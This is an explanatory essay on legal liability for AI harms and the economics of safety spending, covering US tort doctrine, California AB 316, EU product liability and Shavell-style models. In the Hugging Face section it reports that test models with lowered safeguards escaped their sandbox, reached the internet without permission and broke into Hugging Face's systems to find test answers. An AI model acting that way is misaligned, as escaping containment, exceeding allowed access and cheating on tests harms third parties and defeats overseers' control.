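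Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from suits over what their users post. It covers information provided by "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A lab that relied on it would have to argue that somebody else created the chatbot's reply, which is difficult when the lab's own model composed the sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section as members of Congress, have both said it was not meant to cover such replies.

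The labs have a better argument when a reply mostly repeats other people's words. If a chatbot quotes a defamatory web page, the page's author supplied the defamation, and a search engine that displayed the same sentence would not be liable. A summary falls somewhere between quoting and writing something new. This argument would not help in the case of the agent that disabled the alarm, since the furniture maker is not complaining about anything that somebody posted.

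### When someone else acts in between

In almost all of these cases, a person acted between the model's output and the injury. A defendant can escape liability if a later act was so independent and unforeseeable that courts treat it as the real cause. A foreseeable act usually does not relieve the defendant of liability, because reasonable care may have required guarding against it.

Courts have traditionally been reluctant, with some exceptions, to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and the AEI commentary notes that many factors influence each death. In its response to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI has blamed misuse of ChatGPT. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's lawyer alleges that the company twice changed its written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour to require it to engage in discussions of self-harm. If a jury believed that,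 OpenAI could hardly claim not to have foreseen such conversations.

In the Florida shooting cases, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI says that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. This argument is persuasive for facts that anyone could find in a library. It would be less persuasive if the conversation had revealed the gunman's plan, because OpenAI, unlike a library, would then have had a warning.

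A deployer's mistake is easier for a plaintiff to deal with. The lab licensed its model for businesses to put in charge of things, so it could expect some of them to supervise the model badly. The warehouse company's carelessness would probably reduce the lab's share of the $10 million without eliminating it. Liability is harder to divide when more companies are involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that if a business builds an agent on a free open-source model, runs it on a cloud company's computers and injures a third company, it is unclear which of them should pay.

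### What the terms of service can disclaim

OpenAI also cited the limits on liability in its terms when responding to the Raines. Such terms give a lab less protection in injury cases than they appear to. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the lab's terms could not affect the furniture maker or Suzanne Adams. A minor in California can usually cancel a contract. California law also voids clauses that excuse a company from its own fraud, deliberate injury or violation of law, and sellers generally cannot disclaim strict product liability for physical injury.

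Disclaimers work much better between businesses. If the furniture maker collected from the warehouse company, and the licence said that the lab would pay nothing, the warehouse company would probably have to absorb the loss. The contract would then give the lab part of the protection that immunity would, at its customer's expense. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would forbid contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

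### California's rule against blaming the AI

Until recently, a lab might also have tried to argue that the model itself was the independent actor between its own conduct and the harm. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the warehouse case, this would apply to both the lab and the warehouse company.

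Sam Nelson's parents read AB 316 too broadly. They argue in their complaint that once plaintiffs prove that an AI product harmed them, the defendants "will be liable for that harm", however autonomous the AI was. That would be strict liability, whereas AB 316 removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously without creating a new claim. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. The lab in the warehouse case could not argue that "the agent decided to do it", but it could still argue that "no careful company would have predicted this", which may protect it almost as well when a model does something really new.

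### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced some of their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. They obtained limited private data.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said soon afterwards that the company would not sue for now, as eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports. Suppose it later sued for damages in California.

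An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable on that basis, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* This would be the simplest way to hold OpenAI liable, but it would not apply to a hack by an AI system, because an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person and has no tort duties to breach.

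Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if the law treated AI systems as having such duties, because the models were pursuing the goal they had been given. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not when he abandons his post to assault a romantic rival. By the same reasoning, a lab would probably not be liable for a model that pursued its own goal. Extending the employer's rule to AI would therefore not cover the kind of failure that many safety researchers fear most.

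Hugging Face would have to prove negligence instead. The duty of care is an obstacle because it seldom covers purely financial losses, and Hugging Face mainly suffered an intrusion and the cost of dealing with it. A court might treat the compromised servers as damaged property, or the whole loss as financial.

On breach, Weil wrote in July that Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI was unreasonable to reduce the safeguards. Weil was not sure that it was, because there are good reasons to find out what a less constrained model can do. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported facts that seem to support a better argument. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team inside the company had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system.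 Security staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the system, and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. Within days the agents were online again through the same system. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than a week after the agents had begun to use stolen access to Hugging Face.

The lawyers could say that a careful lab would have passed on the May warning and kept the tests shut down until it understood how the agents had escaped. OpenAI would reply that it did respond in July, and that the danger is much clearer in hindsight. As Lawfare explains, courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but the labs had no settled standard for containing a model that can hack. The jury would therefore have little to compare OpenAI's conduct with. But a plaintiff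 may not need to explain how the model works internally. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court might make a similar inference when a model escapes from a closed test.

Causation looks comparatively strong. If OpenAI had kept the tests offline, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the agents' own decisions were to blame. OpenAI could still ask the jury to assign some fault to Hugging Face for the flaws in its software. It could also argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, although the events of May and early July count against that. Later defendants will find that argument harder to make. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to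 happen".

Product liability would not apply, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not sold. Some of the most dangerous things labs do happen before any sale, so product liability law doesn't cover them.

The remaining route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts ask mainly whether an activity is uncommon and creates a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. If Hugging Face could show that OpenAI's testing qualifies, it would not have to prove what OpenAI should have done in May, only that the testing caused a kind of loss the rule covers. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for applying this rule to advanced AI, and Weil compares labs to keepers of wild animals, who are liable for injuries however carefully they confine the animals. Calo thinks courts are unlikely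 to apply the rule under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

Hugging Face would do better to define the activity narrowly. Building AI models is common and useful, but only a few companies deliberately test powerful models at hacking with the safeguards turned down. Even then, evidence that ordinary precautions would have prevented the break-in would strengthen Hugging Face's negligence claim but make it harder to argue for strict liability, which requires that the risk remain however careful everyone is. Strict liability for dangerous activities also usually covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face would again have trouble recovering its financial losses.

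On this evidence, Hugging Face has a good argument that OpenAI was careless, but its argument that the law lets it recover the money is doubtful. That doubt would largely disappear if the agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured patients.

### The hacking statutes

On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the incident, under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group is using AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, and not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

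The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system, or causes access to it, without permission. AB 316 doesn't establish that knowledge, so LASST has to prove it another way. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI says that some staff saw part of the problem and did not recognise its importance, which sounds more like carelessness than knowledge. LASST must also show that the break-in harmed LASST itself. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The group wants changes to how OpenAI develops its models and a court order against further intrusions, so even a complete victory might do more to alter OpenAI's behaviour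 than to compensate anyone.

The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states considered it in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on its users' behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website. This helps companies that sell agents, because responsibility moves to the customer. In July, however, OpenAI had no customer because it was running the agents itself. If a person must have done the accessing, OpenAI's staff are the obvious candidates, although none of them intended it. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might*, calls identifying the right person the challenging part.

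### Governments as plaintiffs

Protection from private lawsuits would still leave AI labs open to government enforcement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law.

On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) describe these suits in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is also suing the company and Sam Altman under the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Axios reported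 in August that more than a dozen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face.

These cases avoid some of the problems private plaintiffs face. A state that alleges deceptive marketing can focus on what OpenAI told the public, without proving why a particular teenager died. But a broad enough preemption clause could block these cases along with the furniture maker's claim.

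### The European Union

The European Union has settled by legislation several questions that American judges are still debating. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's machine or on the supplier's servers. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

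An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

The directive also makes these things easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut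 each of these presumptions. These rules considerably help someone suing over an opaque model when the lab holds all the test records.

The lab can avoid liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market, or that it did but the defect probably did not exist at that point. The second defence does not cover faults in software updates that the lab controlled. The lab also escapes liability if legal requirements themselves caused the defect, but the directive has no safe harbour for merely complying with safety rules. The most valuable defence for an AI lab may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the lab's control. The test is objective, so a lab could not plead ignorance of a fault that published research had already described. Member states can withdraw this defence for some types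 of product.

No contract can exclude the company's liability, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim, so the lab in the warehouse case could not subtract the warehouse company's share. Yet the furniture maker would probably recover less under the directive than under a successful American negligence claim, because the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as her workshop and stock. She could claim for her burns, and for pain and suffering as far as national law allows, but she would have to pursue the other $7 million under the country's ordinary fault rules.

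The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of the 27 EU countries.

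Hugging Face would get nothing under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, not companies. OpenAI could also argue that it never put its research model on the market.

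## How does the threat of damages change spending on safety?

Bessent's argument that liability makes labs safer draws on an old idea in economics. That idea strongly supports his case against blanket immunity, but it offers less support against a safe harbour, whose effect on safety depends on its conditions. It also implies that liability will do little to deter a lab that could cause far more damage than it could pay for.

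### The standard model of accidents

The Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the model that most later work starts from. A company spends an amount x on care. More care makes an accident less likely, so the chance of one, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident causes harm H. Society bears both the cost of care and the average loss from accidents, so the best x is the one that minimises

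x + p(x)H

The combined cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest when the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)H = 1, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and H is the harm it would cause. A company that spends less than this skips precautions that would prevent more expected harm than they cost, while any spending beyond it exceeds the expected harm it prevents.

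Under strict liability, the company spends x on care and also pays for the harm, H, whenever an accident happens. If p(x) is the probability of an accident, the company's expected cost is x + p(x)H. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so a company that cares only about money chooses the level of care that is best for society. The court needs to know how much harm the accident did, but it doesn't need to know anything about AI safety.

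A negligence rule leads to the same level of care in a different way. The court sets the standard of reasonable care at the best x, and the company pays damages only if it spent less. Spending less than x saves some money but exposes the company to damages, and its spending plus expected damages is always higher than the x it would pay to comply.

If the law caps damages at K, the lab chooses its safety spending x to minimise x + p(x)K, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. When K is below the harm H, the lab spends too little on safety. Blanket immunity sets K to zero, so in this model the lab minimises x alone and spends nothing on safety. Real labs have other reasons to avoid accidents, which are discussed later.

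### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab is about to run a powerful model for a year, and an accident would cause $10 billion of harm to strangers. The lab can take no special precautions (option A), add basic tests (B), or add thorough testing and containment (C). Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost |
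|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| B | 50 | 1% | 100 | 150 |
| C | 120 | 0.2% | 20 | 140 |

C is best for society, but its net benefit is only $10 million more than B's. Moving from A to B costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Moving from B to C costs another $70 million and prevents another $80 million.

The next table gives the lab's own expected cost under different rules. In the rows with a safe harbour, a lab that doesn't meet the conditions faces strict liability.

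| Rule | A | B | C | Lab chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, lab can pay in full | 200 | 150 | 140 | C |
| Blanket immunity | 0 | 50 | 120 | A |
| Safe harbour with its standard at B | 200 | 50 | 120 | B |
| Safe harbour with its standard at C | 200 | 150 | 120 | C |
| Safe harbour for filing a $2 million report | 2 | 52 | 122 | A |
| Strict liability, lab has $2 billion to lose | 40 | 70 | 124 | A |
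| Safe harbour at B, lab has $2 billion to lose | 40 | 50 | 120 | A |

With the standard at B, the lab stops at B, because C would cost it $70 million more and bring no extra protection from liability. With the standard at C, the safe harbour produces as much safety as strict liability does. It works like a negligence rule, except that somebody writes the standard down beforehand instead of leaving a jury to decide it after an accident. But victims are worse off than under strict liability, because one accident still happens every 500 years on average and nobody compensates them.

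If the shield's only condition is a $2 million report, the lab files the report and stays at A. The public gets the report, but the risk is still 2%, the same as under immunity. Many shields make an exception for recklessness, which could change the outcome. If a court would treat A as reckless and B as acceptable, filing the report and staying at A would cost the lab $202 million, while filing it and moving to B would cost $52 million. The lab would then move to B because of the exception, not the report.

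### A lab that cannot pay

The last two rows of the table describe a lab that is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on running it safely. Such a company also has less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise pay.

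So a lab's limited assets have the same effect as a legal cap on damages. With $2 billion to lose, the lab in the example faces an expected cost of $40 million at A and $70 million at B, so it stays at A. It also wouldn't pay $50 million to enter a safe harbour set at B, because the lawsuits it would avoid cost it only $40 million on average. The recklessness exception fails here too, because running the risk unprotected costs $40 million, while filing the report and moving to B costs $52 million.

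Under strict liability, the lab chooses A if it has less than $5 billion to lose, B if it has between $5 billion and $8.75 billion to lose, and C if it has more. A damages cap of $4 billion would therefore have the same effect on its safety spending as complete immunity, although victims could still recover up to $4 billion under the cap. Spending changes abruptly at these thresholds only because the lab has just three options. With more options, it would fall more gradually as the cap was lowered.

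A safe harbour with its standard at B attracts any lab with more than $2.5 billion at stake. It makes a lab with $3 billion safer, because strict liability alone would have left that lab at A. But a lab that could pay the whole $10 billion becomes less safe, because it moves from C to B. Whether a given safe harbour helps therefore depends partly on which labs use it.

Shavell also shows that the problem is less severe under negligence. Under strict liability, a company benefits from extra care only because an accident, and therefore the payment, becomes less likely. It gains more under negligence, where meeting the standard means it pays no damages even if an accident happens. A lab with $8 billion to lose would choose B under strict liability, since its expected cost would be $130 million, compared with $136 million for C. If a negligence standard required C, the lab would choose C, because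 its expected cost would fall to $120 million.

A tax equal to the expected harm would work even on the poorer lab. The lab could not pay $10 billion after an accident, but it could pay $200 million a year while it stayed at A, $100 million at B or $20 million at C. After adding the cost of care, it would choose C. The government would have to know the three probabilities, however, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with anything close to that confidence. Direct safety rules require less money from the lab, but they also depend on what the regulator knows. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either, because lawsuits deter less when victims don't sue or companies can't pay, and regulation has its own weaknesses. If that is right, regulating the labs is not by itself a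 reason to stop people suing them.

### Harm for which the lab never pays

The model assumes that every victim sues and collects. If victims recover only 40% of the harm on average, the $10 billion accident costs even the richest lab $4 billion, so it stays at A in the example.

The limits on recovering purely financial losses already give the labs some protection of this kind. If $6 billion of the harm was lost business at companies whose property was undamaged, the lab might owe only the other $4 billion. Ramakrishnan would reduce this protection by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

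Other harms escape liability because they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says weakens companies' incentive to invest in safety. A victim also has to find the lawsuit worth bringing. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident is certain to do $100 of harm unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so the victim doesn't sue, the injurer doesn't spend the dollar, and society loses $100. If the injurer had expected a lawsuit, the expected total cost would have been $4, including the occasional case. The victim has no reason to consider this deterrent effect, because the accident has already happened by the time they decide whether to sue. Courts could compensate for missing lawsuits by awarding more than the harm in those that succeed, which is one economic argument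 for punitive damages.

The rules on causation can have a similar effect. Courts usually hold a defendant liable only if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm. If an agent does great damage and is equally likely to have been running on any of four labs' models, each lab has a 25% chance of being responsible, so none of them pays. Courts have sometimes instead charged each company in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the theoretical model, this restores the right incentive, provided the court knows how dangerous each company's product is. If the court divides the damages by market share, a lab that has spent heavily on safety pays at the same rate as one that has spent nothing.

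Splitting damages between a lab and its deployer also affects the lab's spending on safety. If the lab always expects to owe 60% of the harm under strict liability, its exposure falls to $6 billion and it chooses B instead of C. Negligence does better here too, because a company that is the only one to cut corners owes the full $10 billion.

Juries may also shift some of the fault from the deployer of a generative AI system to the person using it, who usually has less money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors did this, and recommends joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users. That would protect the victim and restore some of the deployer's incentive to spend on safety, because a negligent deployer could have to pay the user's share of the damages if the user couldn't.

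### What a jury can and cannot see

Negligence works as well as strict liability only if courts know what reasonable care is. Courts may not know this for AI, since the labs themselves disagree about which precautions are worth the money.

If a company fears that a jury will underestimate its precautions, it may take more precautions than it should. Labs could reasonably complain about this, but in the example the effect is limited. At C the expected harm is only $20 million, so even if every jury wrongly found the lab negligent, C would cost it $140 million, the same as under strict liability. The lab would therefore never spend more than $20 million extra to avoid those mistakes. A lab at A or B rightly has much more to fear from a jury.

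Mistakes about the standard itself have different effects. If courts predictably require only B, the lab does B, as it would under a weak safe harbour. If they require a precaution that costs $200 million, the lab does C instead and pays damages when there is an accident, because this costs it only $140 million. An excessive standard therefore has the same effect as strict liability, provided that the lab can pay.

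A bigger weakness of negligence is that it does little to encourage care that leaves no trace. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. Nobody can prove this afterwards, so the driver has little reason to do it under negligence, but does have a reason under strict liability. A court can check whether a lab ran a test, but would find it much harder to decide whether the staff reading the monitoring alerts were paying attention, or whether a researcher thought hard enough about a strange result. Written conditions for a safe harbour have the same limitation, perhaps to a greater degree, because the drafters will naturally prefer requirements that an auditor can check.

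The lab also controls much of the evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI system that acts as a doctor and treats the medical record as the central problem. If the record separates the AI's errors from a patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, making the developer pay for the AI's errors gives close to ideal incentives. If the record is too coarse for that, the same payments also insure patients against their own carelessness, and the best rule could be anything from strict liability to a safe harbour or no liability. But developers design the record as well as the advice, and a developer that expects lawsuits can choose logs that will look good in court. A legislature that makes liability depend on records therefore probably has to specify what they contain.

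Strict liability can discourage safety measures if it applies only to some accidents. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) describes a "perfection tax" on safety measures. The stated purpose of an AI safety measure is usually a safe outcome, such as "do not crash". Whenever the measure fails, the product has departed from its intended design, which can count as a malfunction and make the developer strictly liable, however careful it was. Consider a filter that stops the warehouse agent from touching alarms 99 times out of 100. When the filter fails, the lab is strictly liable, whereas a lab that never built a filter might be able to argue that its design was reasonable. The tax comes from treating the two labs differently. If both were strictly liable for every fire, the filter would save its lab money.

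### How much to release, as well as how carefully

The discussion so far has covered only how careful a lab chooses to be. The lab also decides how widely to release a model, how many agents to run, and how often to repeat a dangerous test. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) finds that the two rules affect these decisions differently.

A careful driver still causes some accidents, and one who drives twice as far causes about twice as many. Under strict liability the driver pays for all of them and so has a reason to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. A negligence rule doesn't give careful drivers this reason, because they pay for none of the accidents they cause. Courts ask how people drove but almost never whether the trip was necessary, partly because that would be hard for them to judge.

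The lab faces the same decision when it considers offering its model to a second group of customers. Care at level C would cost another $120 million and leave another $20 million of expected harm, for a full cost of $140 million. If the release would earn $130 million before safety costs, the lab would go ahead under negligence, where it makes $10 million, but not under strict liability, where it loses $10 million. A safe harbour at B encourages even more expansion, because the lab profits from any release that earns over $50 million, although the full cost is $150 million.

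That comparison treats the lab's revenue as the whole benefit of the release. If customers gain $30 million beyond what they pay, the release is worth $160 million, and strict liability would prevent something useful. So the case for strict liability over negligence depends a good deal on whether AI's uncompensated harms are larger than the benefits labs aren't paid for. Nobody has measured either very well. The question is slightly easier for internal tests of hacking ability, because outsiders bear the risk of an escape. A jury in the Hugging Face case would ask how well OpenAI had isolated its tests, but probably not whether it needed to run so many.

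### Customers, deployers and reputation

An immune lab may still want to avoid accidents because they drive customers away. In the example, this lost business takes the place of damages, and the same thresholds apply. If the lab expected a scandal to cost it $3 billion in future business, it would stay at A. It would pay for B only if it expected to lose more than $5 billion, and for C only if it expected to lose more than $8.75 billion.

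Customers push companies hardest to make products safer when they are the potential victims and can judge the danger. If they can see how risky each company's product is, Shavell shows, they will pay less for the dangerous ones, and companies will take the right amount of care without any liability. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for it, so without liability it spends nothing. A business buying an AI agent will soon notice if it gives bad answers, but is unlikely to notice whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.2%. And when the victims are strangers, such as the furniture maker next door to that business, even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for their protection.

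The deployer might care about a potential victim's safety if it is the one she will sue. Recent models of AI liability examine this relationship in more detail than the older theory did. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor, who consults an AI system before choosing between a safe course and a risky one that might injure a third party. Sometimes the system is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make the system reliable more often, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent. The doctor can pay to check the answer, and loses some reputation if a patient is harmed, whoever is legally liable.

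De Chiara and colleagues compare liability for a doctor who uses an AI system with liability for the system's developer. If the doctor is liable, the doctor makes the right decisions about when to trust the system and when to check it, but the developer has no reason to improve it, because nobody can observe the improvement and pay for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in improving the system, and the doctor checks less. They find that holding the doctor liable is better only when it is critical that someone checks. Once the system is accurate enough to do without checking, the developer should be liable. They also find that when people become better at supervising AI, the developer may respond by making it less accurate.

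Giving labs immunity while leaving deployers liable would be like making only the doctor liable. On this model, that makes sense for a tool whose answers a professional reads before acting on them, but much less sense for an agent that runs a warehouse overnight unsupervised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes more broadly from Shavell's theory that when several companies could each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages it to spend too little on safety.

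Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about contracts. In the basic setup, one lab supplies a model to several competing businesses, which bear all the costs of accidents. The lab still invests in safety because those businesses will pay more for access to a safer model. But it may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it has to bargain over the fee and so keeps only part of the value it creates. The results are similar in an extension where the lab is also liable, because it passes that cost on in its fees. Whether the victim sues the lab or the business using its model therefore matters less than one might expect.

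This channel works only if the deployer has enough money to be worth suing. A warehouse company with assets of $3 million has no reason to pay extra for a model that makes a $10 billion accident less likely, because it would be bankrupt before the damages reached that figure. Tsoy also limits the analysis to smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. Contracts could therefore replace part of a lab's liability for everyday harms that fall on solvent businesses, but they are a poor substitute for liability in the accidents in the worked example.

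Full liability for a deployer is not always best. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search the bank's software for flaws. The more the bank has to pay for a breach, the faster it makes repairs, but an attacker who expects the repairs hurries to strike first. The bank can end up spending more on extra defence than it saves in expected harm, so partial liability can be better. Heavier liability works better if the bank gets the AI model before the attacker does, and with a long enough head start full liability is usually best. The result concerns the bank's liability and depends on an opponent who reacts. It therefore carries over to theft and sabotage but not to ordinary accidents such as battery fires, which don't happen sooner because a lab has begun testing.

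### Rivals

Competition can push safety spending in either direction. In Tsoy's model, accidents raise a business's own costs, so businesses that use AI, each hoping to take customers from the others, spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But if safety mainly takes time, and customers go to whoever releases first, a more careful business loses sales. In the worked example, suppose C delayed the release and the lab lost $20 million in sales to a rival. Under strict liability the lab would then choose B, which would cost it $150 million, over C, which would cost it $160 million. The lab counts the lost sales as a cost even though society loses nothing from them if the rival's product is as good and as safe. With a safe harbour or negligence standard set at C, the lab would still choose C, because it would cost the lab only $140 million.

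*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a more extreme race. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs' stakes, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize. Gan takes the level of risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. This figure is illustrative, not an estimate of the real risk.

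In the baseline, the labs race through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. They don't slow down because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and each wants the prize.

Gan then makes each lab count all the danger it adds, while leaving the race for the prize in place. The risk falls from 75% to 33%, which closes about three fifths of the gap between racing and the common rule. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the same change lowers it to roughly 8%, against 4% under the common rule, closing about four fifths of the gap. Gan does not present this change as a liability rule, but it is fairly close to what perfect liability towards the other labs would achieve. On these assumptions, liability would greatly reduce the risk, but a lab would still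 have a strong reason to hurry.

Actual liability could be stronger than this, because it would also cover harm to the public, which Gan's labs ignore. It could be much weaker, since a catastrophe that destroyed the labs would leave nobody to pay damages. Damages can slow this race only if the labs expect to survive the accident, or if earlier, smaller accidents cost them enough to change how they work.

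In Gan's model, labs race harder when safety requirements lower the danger. Raising the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25% therefore reduces the risk only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same requirement reduces it to 4%. A safe harbour that required tests and audits but didn't limit pace would lose some of its benefit for the same reason. Congress could add a limit on pace to the conditions, and labs could comply without any agreement among themselves. But a safe harbour is optional, so a lab that wanted the prize more than the legal protection could stay outside and keep much of the danger in place. When a single lab in the model slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk is still 57%.

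## Why might AI labs deserve protection from lawsuits?

In the economic model, a lab that causes harm pays damages equal to that harm. People who want to protect AI labs mostly reply that courts often hold the wrong company liable or award the wrong amount, and that labs that fear this will withhold useful products or hide what they know.

Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes the fullest case for protecting labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting labs that hold a private safety certificate from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. A lab would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Labs would also remain liable for their own conduct. Ball thinks a developer could and probably should face a tort claim if its model broke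 out of a test and began defrauding people online.

He also does not want to keep the practical immunity that software companies have long had, thanks to their disclaimers and the difficulty of proving that code caused a physical injury. In Hyperdimensional, he called this immunity a "liability wall" and doubted that it should last much longer for AI.

A shield against lawsuits over misuse is much narrower than the exemption Bessent refused. Nobody misused the agent in the warehouse case, so the furniture maker could still sue the lab. She would lose that claim only in the variation where an arsonist persuades the agent to switch off the alarm. But some of Ball's arguments, if they are right, would also excuse a lab's own carelessness, though he doesn't use them for that.

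### Railways, telephones and electricity

In Hyperdimensional, Ball compares AI to railways, telecommunications, electricity and the internet. In each case, he says, the United States removed or severely limited the provider's liability for what customers did with the service. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may owe damages if a line it neglected starts a fire, but nobody would sue it because a burglar used an electric drill.

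Ball also explains the pattern by arguing that people will use AI in nearly everything they do, so a lab that had to pay for all the misuse would be paying for much of what goes wrong in the world. He asks readers to imagine that humans are still apes and that someone finds and sells spring water that gives them human intelligence. If the seller owed damages for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, nobody could stay in the business. Courts usually limit liability to harms the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, but Ball doubts this would help, because it is hard to name a misuse of intelligence that its maker could not have foreseen. He sees a warning in SB 222, a California bill that would let people sue fossil fuel companies over the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, on the theory that their products warmed the climate.

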